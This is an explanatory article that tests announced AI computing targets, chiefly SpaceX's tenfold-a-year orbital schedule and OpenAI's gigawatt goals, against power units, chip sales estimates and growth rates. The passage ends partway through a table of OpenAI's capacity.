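# Can AI power capacity grow tenfold a year? Gigawatt targets tested against chip production, electricity, construction and base rates

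## What a gigawatt of AI computing measures

Companies that build AI data centres usually give the size of these centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. In June 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, would try to put AI computers into orbit at an "annualized rate of a gigawatt per year" by the end of 2027 (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX unveils 11 million square foot Gigasat factory*). He said it would then multiply that rate by ten each year. Can AI capacity, in orbit or on the ground, grow tenfold in a year and keep doing so?

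The answer depends a good deal on what one counts, because the same building can have several valid gigawatt figures and the same growth path can have several valid rates.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses or supplies energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so electricity is billed in watt-hours. According to *How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a generator of 100 megawatts (MW), or a tenth of a gigawatt, produces 2,400 megawatt-hours in a day at full output and 876,000 in a year. Ten such generators supply 1 GW, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a year.

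"A gigawatt per year" is a rate of building, not an amount of energy. It means adding 1 GW of new equipment each year. Each gigawatt added could then use up to 8.76 TWh in every year it runs.

### One data centre, several numbers

A data centre whose whole site can draw at most 1 GW has a facility power of 1 GW, but much of that never reaches an AI processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that in a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation, the complete servers draw 1.53 watts for every watt their AI processors draw, because they also contain ordinary processors, storage and connections. Network switches and management machines outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The whole site therefore draws about 2.44 watts for every watt the AI processors draw.

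Dividing the imagined site's 1,000 MW by 1.4 leaves about 714 MW for all the computing equipment, known as the IT power. Dividing that by 1.14 gives 627 MW for the servers, and dividing again by 1.53 gives 410 MW for the AI processors, or 41% of the total. Ostrovsky (2026) likewise writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips.

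The 1.4 is the least certain of the three factors. It is the ratio of facility power to IT power, which engineers call "power usage effectiveness", or PUE, and normally average over a long period. Epoch AI needs the peak value, which should be a little higher because hot summer days require more cooling. In its data-centre database methodology, Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. At 1.2, the imagined site would have 833 MW of IT power instead of 714.

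Public statements often leave the layer unclear, and they sometimes switch layers midway. On an earnings call in August 2026, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026), SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute" and expected to pass 2 GW by the end of the year. When an analyst pressed him, Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, or close to 15 GW allowing for delays. The 2 GW and 20 GW figures don't establish a tenfold increase in compute in a year, because the first describes compute and the second describes power and cooling. If the 20 GW means facility power, it would support only about 14 GW of IT power at a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.4. Power and cooling can also be ready before any chips arrive.

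### Capacity and average draw

Nameplate capacity is the most power that a piece of equipment is rated to draw or supply. For generators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry, *Generator nameplate capacity* (2021), refers to a physical plate on the machine. For data centres, the meaning varies. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses the term for the computing load that a facility's design allows for. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses it for the whole facility, including cooling.

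The average draw is lower on either meaning, because operators size their wiring, cooling and grid contracts for peak demand. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a server that draws 7.3 kilowatts on average and 8.5 at its peak, a ratio of 86%, and sizes the power system for the peak. The gap can be wider. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a simulated data centre with 10 MW for its computers, running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs based on records from the Shanghai AI Lab. Even with every machine in use, it drew at most about 7.3 MW.

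*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs 185 days of demand from an AI fleet and puts average demand at 82% of the fleet's peak. This figure isn't directly comparable with the simulation's 73%, which is peak demand as a share of the rating.

The work that servers do also matters, perhaps more than anything else here. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power by weighting its busy and idle power by its utilisation, the share of its computing capacity in use. They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power and that servers training new models run at 80% utilisation. They assume that servers answering users' requests will run at about 20% utilisation in 2030, because operators must provide enough of them for the busiest hours. If a busy server draws its full rating, which is a generous assumption, a training server averages 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 20%, or 84%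 of its rating, and a server answering requests averages 36%. The 20% utilisation figure is based on conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues note that verifiable data are lacking.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* estimates yearly energy use by multiplying facility capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by a coefficient for average use. Its scenarios include coefficients of 0.58 and, for a fleet weighted toward AI, 0.70. At those values, the imagined 1 GW site would average 580 to 700 MW and use 5.1 to 6.1 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at constant full power.

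The last and largest number is the size of the grid connection, which a data centre requests from its utility to cover all its needs plus a margin. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of their connection on average, but warn that this is poorly documented. If the imagined site is typical in this respect, its connection would be between 1.2 and 1.4 GW.

| What one counts at the imagined site | Power |
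|---|---|
| AI processors, at their rating | 410 MW |
| Complete servers | 627 MW |
| IT power | 714 MW |
| Facility power | 1,000 MW |
| Average draw over a year | 580–700 MW |
| Grid connection, if average use is 50% | 1,160–1,400 MW |

The top and bottom rows can differ by a factor of more than three. Chip production relates to the top row and utility planning relates to the bottom two, so chip supply and electricity supply have to be converted to the same measure before they can be compared.

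### Stock, flow and annualised rate

Installed capacity is a stock, the total AI power capacity in place at a given moment, measured in GW. Annual additions are a flow, the capacity that builders add within a year, measured in GW per year. Smith and colleagues expect US data centres of every kind to use 649 TWh in 2030. That is an average of 74 GW, which at 50% use corresponds to a stock of 148 GW of grid connections. Reaching that stock from the 2024 level takes a flow of about 17.4 GW of new connections a year.

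An annualised rate is also a flow, but it is measured over a shorter period and scaled up to a full year. A company that adds 83 MW in a month is building at an annualised rate of 1 GW per year. It could announce that rate after a single good month, with less than 0.1 GW in place.

A quantity that grows tenfold a year at a steady percentage rate grows by about 21% a month and doubles about every 3.6 months (10^0.301 ≈ 2, and 0.301 years is about 3.6 months). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the IT power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, tenfold growth takes about 2.8 years.

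### Why a rate of 100 GW is not 100 GW

If the annualised rate of additions grows exponentially from 10 to 100 GW per year between one January and the next, the industry adds about 39 GW that year, not 100 GW, because the rate reaches 100 GW per year only at the end.

The rate stood at 100 only at the very end. At time t, measured in years from January, it was 10 × 10^t, and the capacity added over the year is the area under that curve:

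(100 − 10) / ln 10 = 90 / 2.303 ≈ 39 GW

About 9 GW of the 39 GW is added in the first six months and about 30 GW in the last six, including 7.6 GW in December alone. The total also depends on how the rate of additions rises during the year. The 39 GW figure assumes steady exponential growth, which is the natural reading of "tenfold each year". A straight-line rise would add 55 GW, while a rate that stayed at 10 GW a year until a final jump in December would add little more than 10 GW.

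The same calculation gives 3.9 GW for the year before, when the rate rose from 1 to 10 GW a year. Annual additions therefore also grow tenfold, from 3.9 to 39 GW, so either measure works if used consistently. Comparing one year's additions (3.9 GW) with the next year's closing rate (100 GW a year) overstates growth as more than twenty-five-fold. If the rate kept growing at the same pace, additions over the preceding twelve months would reach 100 GW about five months later.

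When the rate of building rises tenfold in a year, installed capacity can grow by much less. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run all at once. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold and then by 2.5 for everything around the chips, so the estimate is of maximum facility power. If the example year starts with 30 GW installed and nothing is retired, adding 39 GW brings the total to 69 GW, which is 2.3 times the starting level.

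### Three units for chips

Gigawatts measure the electrical power that computers draw. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year. At that pace, a gigawatt of this year's chips provides about 1.4 times the computing capacity of a gigawatt of last year's, and a tenfold rise in computing capacity in one year needs about a sevenfold rise in power.

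A wafer start is one silicon disc entering production at a chip factory, and the industry measures a factory's size in wafer starts per month. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that manufacturers package beside an AI processor to supply it with data fast enough.

### How large these numbers are

The Grand Coulee dam in Washington State has the largest capacity of any US power station, at 7.1 GW. The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona is second, at 3.9 GW, but it generated more electricity in 2022. Based on EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* (2023), Palo Verde's output that year averaged 3.6 GW and Grand Coulee's averaged 2.4 GW. EIA calls the ratio of actual output to output at continuous full power the capacity factor, which was about 93% for Palo Verde and 34% for Grand Coulee. One gigawatt of AI computing in constant use would take more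 than a quarter of Palo Verde's output.

New York State's peak demand, meaning average demand over the single busiest hour, was about 31 GW in 2025. *Power Trends 2026* (NYISO, 2026), from the state's grid operator, gives 31,405 MW, while the operator's earlier *June Heatwave Tests Electric Grid in New York* (NYISO, 2025) gives 31,857 MW. The 39 GW in the worked example would exceed the state's record of 33,956 MW, set in July 2013 (NYISO, 2026).

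*U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the United States generated 4,430 TWh in 2025, an average of 506 GW over 8,760 hours. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 4,539 TWh for 2026, an average of 518 GW.

The figure for American generation is an average, so comparing it with AI capacity requires converting that capacity to average power use. At an average use of 70%, 100 GW of facility capacity would draw 70 GW, which is about a seventh of American generation rather than the fifth implied by full capacity. On the same assumption, a terawatt would draw 700 GW, well above the current average output of all the country's power stations combined.

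## The announced targets, from one gigawatt to a terawatt

Musk set out the tenfold schedule on 8 June 2026, in a 30-minute video he shared on X. SpaceX made the video, as the host's mention of "our Starlink team" in the transcript from The Singju Post (2026) shows. The company was about to go public, and according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026), the orbital project was driving the share sale.

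Musk was less confident about each larger target. Tom's Hardware quotes him describing an annualised rate of 1 GW a year by the end of 2027 as something SpaceX would "try to do and think we probably can do". He planned the tenfold growth after that only "aspirationally". It would bring the rate to 10 GW a year in two and a half years, or about December 2028, and "maybe 100 gigawatts" a year in three and a half, or about December 2029. He also hoped to reach a terawatt a year, depending on progress in chip making, but gave no date.

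All of these figures are rates of adding capacity, not totals. Tom's Hardware overstates Musk's 1 GW target when it summarises it as 1 GW of capacity in orbit by the end of 2027, and when it estimates that SpaceX would have to launch more than 6,000 satellites in a single year. The first satellite design, AI1, has a computing payload that draws up to 150 kilowatts (kW), so a full gigawatt would take about 6,700 satellites. But Musk's target is an annualised rate, which SpaceX could reach with about 560 satellites in a single month.

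The later steps are much harder to meet on a technicality. If the launch rate in Musk's schedule rose smoothly from 1 to 100 GW a year, SpaceX would launch roughly 43 GW over 2028 and 2029. The 150 kW figure covers only the computers, so these gigawatts are close to IT power. On the ground, the same computers would need 52 to 60 GW of facility power, at facility-to-IT ratios of 1.2 to 1.4. That is nearly twice the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

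### What SpaceX told investors

Five days before the video, SpaceX filed a new version of its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so its wording there tends to be more careful than in an interview.

In the prospectus, SpaceX expects to begin deploying its AI satellites "as early as 2028". If so, the launch rate at the end of 2027 will be zero. SpaceX gives a slightly earlier date on a web page, where it writes that its new Texas factory will allow production and deployment of thousands of AI satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". Musk may have meant the factory's output, which could reach a rate of 1 GW a year some months before launches do. But in the video he spoke of computing in space, and if he meant launches, the video conflicts with the prospectus.

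SpaceX's prospectus gives no date for the 100 GW goal. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, quotes the original version of 20 May, which calls launching 100 GW of computing a year SpaceX's "goal over time". The June version makes 100 GW a ceiling, describing "the ambition of deploying up to 100 gigawatts of power to orbit annually". The company warns that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine". It also describes a smaller business, launching about 10 GW a year, that it believes would still bring strong returns.

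We can learn little from the general warnings in SpaceX's prospectus, because companies warn about nearly everything in such documents. SpaceX states that its 100 GW goal requires no fundamental technological advances, but it also lists orbital computing among initiatives that involve "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist". The specific statements are more informative. If SpaceX firmly expected to launch at a rate of 100 GW a year by the end of 2029, it would have little reason to tell investors that its first satellites may fly in 2028 and that a tenth of the goal would be enough.

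The 100 GW in SpaceX's prospectus is a measure of computing capacity, as in Musk's video, although the prospectus sometimes calls it "power" and sometimes "AI compute capacity". SpaceX calculates the figure by assuming that its satellites carry 100 kW of computing per tonne and that it launches a million tonnes of them a year.

SpaceX also equates the 100 GW with about a fifth of American power production in 2025. That is accurate if the satellites run continuously, but it counts only one year's launches. At a steady launch rate, the total in orbit would keep growing until old satellites started to retire. If a data centre in space has a useful life of five years, as Nishball and colleagues assume, launching 100 GW a year would level off at about 500 GW in orbit, roughly the combined average output of all power stations in the United States.

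That is far more than the constellation SpaceX has described. According to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), the company envisions a million satellites that generate 120 GW in total. SpaceX would reach that total in a little over 14 months if it launched 100 GW a year. For a million satellites to hold 500 GW, each would need to carry about 500 kW of computing, more than three times the peak of the first design.

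### The February prediction

Musk had given a different schedule four months earlier. On 5 February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, that he expected at least "a few hundred gigawatts per year" of AI in space, and rising, in five years, which would be early 2031.

The February and June statements are consistent only if growth slows sharply after 2029. If "a few hundred" means 300, SpaceX's launch rate would triple in 14 months, from 100 GW a year in December 2029 to 300 in February 2031. If the rate instead kept growing tenfold a year, it would pass 300 GW a year in mid-2030 and be well over a terawatt a year by February 2031.

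In February, Musk also said he expected SpaceX to launch and operate more AI in space each year than the cumulative total on Earth. This target is much less stable than a number of gigawatts, because it depends on how much everybody else builds. If data centres on the ground reached 500 GW by 2031, launching 300 GW a year would meet the gigawatt prediction but not this one. Patel put the world's total at the time of the interview at perhaps 20 to 25 GW.

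Musk also told Patel that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within 36 months, and probably closer to 30, which means between August 2028 and February 2029. SpaceX's prospectus is again vaguer, saying that orbital data centres "can eventually achieve a lower cost" than those on the ground.

Musk also said on the podcast that SpaceX and Tesla, his car company, were both building toward 100 GW a year of solar cell production. That figure measures the electrical output of solar panels, some of which are for use on the ground, and meeting it wouldn't put any computers in orbit.

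### A terawatt, and a hundred terawatts

The terawatt target has appeared in at least three forms, each with a different condition. In February, Musk told Patel that launches from Earth could reach about a terawatt a year before the supply of rocket fuel became a problem. Going further would mean launching from the Moon, he said, which might allow a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) a year. In its June prospectus, SpaceX linked the Moon to the terawatt target itself, writing that a lunar presence "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". In the June video, Musk said the target depended on chip making.

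The remaining terawatt target comes from Terafab, a chip-making project that SpaceX and Tesla announced in March 2026 and Intel joined in April. Its long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware each year. This is also an annual rate, but it measures chip production, and some of the chips could go into data centres on the ground. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework. According to the prospectus, they have not yet set any timelines, milestones or spending for specific projects, and SpaceX expects to keep buying a significant portion of its hardware from other suppliers.

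These statements don't support any date for reaching a terawatt a year. Extending the June schedule by another tenfold step gives December 2030, but Musk didn't extend it that far in the words Tom's Hardware quotes.

The prospectus also confirms news reports linking Musk's pay to a target of 100 TW a year. In November 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, granted him a share award that depended on its valuation. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and on 23 March it replaced the award with about 302 million restricted shares. These vest in 12 portions as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, but none vest until SpaceX also completes "non-Earth-based data centers capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year".

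The unit is unclear, because a data centre that can deliver 100 TW suggests total capacity, while "per year" suggests the capacity launched annually. 100 TW is a thousand times the 100 GW in SpaceX's own goal and about 200 times the average output of all American power stations in 2025. Even if the launch rate grew tenfold every year from 1 GW a year in December 2027, it would not reach 100 TW a year until December 2032.

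The award's 100 TW condition isn't much evidence of what SpaceX expects to build. The award has no stated deadline, Musk only has to remain employed, and he can vote the shares in the meantime. A separate award of a billion shares requires a permanent Mars colony with at least a million inhabitants. Both conditions look like statements of ambition rather than forecasts.

### The ground target

SpaceX has a separate target for data centres on the ground, which Musk discussed on the company's earnings call in August 2026. Reports of the call seem to differ on the size of that target by a factor of two or more.

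Fortune reports that the 20 GW of power and cooling is expected by the end of 2027, or close to 15 GW with delays. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, Musk said capacity would be closer to 10 GW than to 5. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, another SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), reports an aim of adding 6 to 8 GW during 2027 "conservatively", and possibly well over 10 GW.

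These reports may all be accurate. The SemiAnalysis figure of 6 to 8 GW is for new capacity, and SpaceX expects to have a little over 2 GW installed at the end of 2026. Together they give a total of between 8 and 10 GW, which agrees with The Decoder's report.

The 15 to 20 GW can also fit. Musk explained to Patel in February how he works out the electricity supply for a data centre. He starts with the computing and networking equipment and adds 40% for cooling on the hottest days. He then adds another 20–25%, because some generators will be out of service at any given time. Under those rules, each gigawatt of IT power needs 1.68 to 1.75 GW of generation:

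1.4 × 1.20 = 1.68 and 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75

So 20 GW of generation would support 11.4 to 11.9 GW of IT power, and 15 GW would support about 8.6 to 8.9 GW. All three reports would then put the company's computing between 8 and 12 GW at the end of 2027. This assumes Musk used the same accounting in August, which none of the reports establishes. If the 20 GW excludes spare generators, it would support about 14 GW of computing, and the reports' figures would be further apart.

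The starting figure of 1.4 GW probably refers to computing equipment. In the June prospectus, SpaceX reports about 1.0 GW of "compute power" at its two large Memphis-area sites and notes that more power is available there. It expects the next phase to add 400 MW of computing, which would account for the 1.4 GW it reported at the end of June.

Growing from 1.4 GW to 2 GW in six months is equivalent to doubling each year. Growing from 2 GW to between 8 and 10 GW during 2027 would be a four- to fivefold increase. Annual additions would grow somewhat more, by a factor of five to nearly seven, from a rate of 1.2 GW a year in the second half of 2026 (0.6 GW in six months) to between 6 and 8 GW in 2027. The Decoder estimates that the expansion would take well over a million of Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips and possibly more than two million.

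These growth rates are exceptionally high but still below tenfold. The ground target also builds on more than a gigawatt of working equipment, while the orbital target starts from zero.

### OpenAI's gigawatt a week

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that he wanted a factory able to produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That is 52 GW a year, about half of SpaceX's 100 GW goal. Altman set no date, so the target implies no particular growth rate.

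Press reports from the same month put OpenAI's internal goal at 250 GW by 2033, which is a stock with a date. Assume that OpenAI had about 2 GW at the end of 2025 and would reach 250 GW at the end of 2033. It would then need to multiply its capacity by 125 in eight years:

125^(1/8) ≈ 1.83

This is growth of 83% a year, which would take about 3.8 years to produce a tenfold increase. The growth rate depends only slightly on the starting point. Capacity would have to multiply by 2.0 each year from 1 GW at the end of 2025, or by 1.7 from 4 GW. If "by 2033" means the start of that year, the yearly multiple from 2 GW is also about 2.0.

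On the 83% path, OpenAI would reach a build rate of a gigawatt a week in early 2032, with about 86 GW installed. The weekly gigawatt could therefore be a milestone on the way to 250 GW. To reach 250 GW on time, OpenAI would have to add about 113 GW in 2033 alone, or more than 2 GW a week.

OpenAI's announced supply agreements are much smaller than its reported 2033 goal. The Decoder lists 6 GW of AMD chips, at least 10 GW of Nvidia chips and around 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips. The total of at least 18 GW is 7% of the goal, or about four months of production at a gigawatt a week. For Anthropic, the same article lists up to 5 GW of additional capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 GW using Google's chips. These are announced totals without delivery dates, so they can't be converted into yearly growth.

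### Growth implied by each target

The only target of tenfold growth in a year comes from Musk's video of 8 June. Every other dated target implies slower growth, from a little under twofold a year for OpenAI to between fivefold and sevenfold for SpaceX.

The February prediction needs an assumed starting point, since SpaceX had no orbital computing at the time. The table measures growth from the June target of 1 GW a year in December 2027 to 300 GW a year in February 2031, which gives a yearly multiple of about 6.3. An endpoint of 200 GW a year would give a multiple of 5.5, and 500 GW a year would give 7.4.

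| Announced | Target | Date | What the gigawatts measure | Stock or flow | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | OpenAI: 1 GW a week | None | AI infrastructure, layer unclear | Flow | None without a date |
| Sept 2025 (press reports) | OpenAI: 250 GW | 2033 | Layer unclear | Stock | 1.8-fold, from an assumed 2 GW at end of 2025 |
| Feb 2026 | SpaceX, orbit: "a few hundred" GW a year | Early 2031 | Computing in space | Flow | About 6-fold, from 1 GW a year at end of 2027 |
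| March 2026 | Terafab: 1 TW a year | None | Chips produced | Flow | None without a date |
| March 2026 | Musk's share award: 100 TW "per year" | None | Computing away from Earth | Unclear | None without a date |
| May and June 2026 | SpaceX prospectus: 100 GW a year | None | Computing launched | Flow | None without a date |
| 8 June 2026 | SpaceX, orbit: 1 GW a year | End of 2027 | Computing launched | Flow | Undefined, starts from zero |
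| 8 June 2026 | SpaceX, orbit: 10 GW a year | End of 2028 | Computing launched | Flow | 10-fold |
| 8 June 2026 | SpaceX, orbit: "maybe" 100 GW a year | End of 2029 | Computing launched | Flow | 10-fold |
| 8 June 2026 | SpaceX, orbit: 1 TW a year | None | Computing launched | Flow | None without a date |
| Aug 2026 | SpaceX, ground: over 2 GW | End of 2026 | Installed computing | Stock | 2-fold, from 1.4 GW in mid-2026 |
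| Aug 2026 | SpaceX, ground: closer to 10 GW than 5 | End of 2027 | Installed computing | Stock | 4- to 5-fold |
| Aug 2026 | SpaceX, ground: 6–8 GW added | During 2027 | Additions | Flow | 5- to 7-fold, from the pace of late 2026 |
| Aug 2026 | SpaceX, ground: 15–20 GW | End of 2027 | Power and cooling | Stock | No comparable starting figure |

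## How fast AI capacity has grown, in gigawatts and in chips

In 2025 the AI industry added about twice as many gigawatts of capacity as in 2024. Measured in computing capacity, the 2025 additions were almost three times those of 2024. A tenfold target has to be compared with the growth rate for the same measure.

Nobody meters the world's AI computers, so these rates come from estimates. Most of the public ones are by Epoch AI.

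### From chip sales to gigawatts

Chip makers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, then divides each model's share by its estimated average price.

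Take the B300, a chip that Nvidia began selling in mid-2025. For the third quarter of that year, the sales table from Epoch AI implies B300 revenue of about $23.3 billion at an average price of $43,000:

$23.3 billion / $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 × 1,400 watts ≈ 757 MW

757 MW × 2.5 ≈ 1.9 GW

The 1,400 watts is the chip's thermal design power, which is roughly the most it can draw continuously. The 2.5 is rounded up from 2.44, the ratio of facility power to chip power at a site full of GB200 systems. The result is therefore facility power, and a single chip model added almost 2 GW of it in three months.

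Epoch AI uses different methods for other makers' chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's total payments from Broadcom's revenue, and the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on a disclosure by Amazon for that company's Trainium chips, and on outside analysts for Huawei's chips.

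Epoch AI reached its total of about 30 GW for the end of 2025 by adding up all the chips sold since the start of 2022 in this way. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the chips alone at over 10 GW and their computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

### How far off the 30 GW could be

The estimate is probably a little low for chips sold by the end of 2025 and a little high for chips in use.

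The figure may be low because Nvidia's and Google's data for the last quarter ran only to about the end of October, and Epoch AI extrapolated the rest. But the chips in its published table add up to 11.8 GW without extrapolation, or 29.6 GW with the multiplier. The Stanford AI Index gives the same two numbers, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026).

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* has fuller figures for the quarter, totaling about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If each maker's chips needed as much power per H100-equivalent as in the previous quarter, the quarter's chips needed about 2.4 GW, compared with 0.9 GW in the incomplete table. This raises the overall total to 13.3 GW of chip power, or 33 GW of facility power.

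The multiplier of 2.5 could be too high or too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes a data centre's total power as "roughly twice" that of its chips. A lower value makes sense for the largest cloud companies, because a peak facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.4 cuts the multiplier to about 2.1. But the 2.5 comes from GB200 servers, and older servers had larger overheads. An H100 is rated at 700 watts but needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, which implies a multiplier of 2.5 at a ratio of 1.2 and 2.9 at a ratio of 1.4. For a mixed fleet, 2.5 looks like a fair middle value.

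We can check Epoch AI's Nvidia chip counts against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia's shipments outside China had reached 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These differences mostly cancel out in total rated power, which would be only about 6% higher with Huang's counts. The counts for individual chip models and quarters are much less certain, with most 90% intervals spanning a factor of about two. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Trainium figures.

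Fewer chips are in use than have been sold because delivered chips take time to install. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, assumes a delay of one quarter and so estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025. Subtracting the last quarter's sales from the 33 GW leaves about 27 GW.

AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 GW, which Business Today mistakenly describes as the power they "were using". If they used 70% of that capacity on average, they would draw about 21 GW.

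Some smaller errors remain, but none is likely to change the total much. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips or count chips from small makers such as Groq and Cerebras, and its table has no power rating for about a million older Amazon chips.

### Gigawatts added each year

Most of the announced targets are rates of addition, so yearly sales are a better comparison than the total. Summing the quarters in Epoch AI's table, with the fuller estimate for late 2025, gives the following:

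| Year | Rated power of chips sold | Facility power (× 2.5) | Computing capacity sold, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.35 GW | 0.9 GW | 0.3 million |
| 2023 | 1.07 GW | 2.7 GW | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 3.98 GW | 10 GW | 5.3 million |
| 2025 | about 7.9 GW | about 20 GW | about 14 million |

Part of the jump from 2.7 to 10 GW in 2024 arises because the table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from that year. For Nvidia and Google alone, the gigawatts added grew 3.0-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

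Growth hardly slowed in H100-equivalents, despite the sharp slowdown in gigawatts. Measured in H100-equivalents, the same two companies' sales grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 2.9-fold in 2025. In 2024, Nvidia sold mostly Hopper chips, so power and computing capacity rose together. In 2025, it switched to Blackwell. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100 but only 1.7 times the rated power, so each gigawatt provided much more computing capacity.

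Efficiency therefore improves in steps, when a new generation of chips arrives, so one year's growth in gigawatts doesn't reliably predict the next year's. If demand for computing drives growth, gigawatts should grow faster between generations than while a new one is being introduced. The average growth over 2024 and 2025, about 2.4-fold a year for Nvidia and Google, is safer to use.

The 2.4 GW of chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 correspond to an annual rate of about 24 GW of facility power, or 17 GW of IT power. Musk's orbital target for the end of 2029, "maybe" 100 GW a year, is close to a measure of IT power. Meeting it would mean one company launching computers at about six times the rate at which the whole industry was selling them four years earlier.

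The total has also grown much less than tenfold a year. On these figures, it rose 2.5-fold, from 13.5 GW at the end of 2024 to about 33 GW a year later. In July 2026, Ostrovsky put AI's worldwide power needs at tens of gigawatts and wrote that data-centre power requirements were roughly doubling every year. If the trend continues, Ostrovsky expects that American AI data centres could need a total of 100 GW by the end of the decade, which is the amount SpaceX aims to add every year.

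### How many chips a gigawatt holds

Converting gigawatts into chips requires the IT power per chip, including its share of the server and the network. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes the power of a common server configuration, divides it by the number of AI chips inside and multiplies by 1.14 to account for equipment outside the server. For the GB200, that is 1,833 watts × 1.14, or about 2,090 watts per chip. A gigawatt of IT power therefore supports about 478,000 GB200s, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at 2.53 per chip.

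The same method gives very different results for other chips:

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per GW of IT power | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (on sale from 2020) | 926 W | 1,080,000 | 340,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,453 W | 688,000 | 688,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,148,000 | 754,000 |
| Nvidia B200 in GB200 systems (late 2024) | 2,090 W | 478,000 | 1,210,000 |
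| Nvidia B300 in GB300 systems (2025) | 2,216 W | 451,000 | 1,140,000 |

A gigawatt now powers fewer than half as many chips as it did with the A100, but it provides more than three times the computing capacity. The B300 provides slightly less capacity per gigawatt than the B200 when measured in H100-equivalents, because that unit counts only peak 8-bit arithmetic and much of Nvidia's improvement in the B300 was to its memory.

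If a target refers to facility power, each gigawatt supports even fewer chips. At a ratio of 1.4, it supports about 342,000 GB200 chips instead of 478,000.

SpaceX's Memphis-area sites are a useful test of the conversion. The older site, Colossus 1, has 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, which need about 350 MW at these rates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates 946 MW of IT power in November for the newer site, Colossus 2. The total is 1.3 GW, close to the 1.4 GW SpaceX reported for the middle of the year.

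### OpenAI's growth in two units

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts over several years. Its capacity roughly tripled each year: the company finished 2023 with 0.2 GW, 2024 with 0.6 GW and 2025 with about 1.9 GW. OpenAI rents nearly all of it from cloud companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the same figures into H100-equivalents and finds that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year:

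| End of year | Capacity | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
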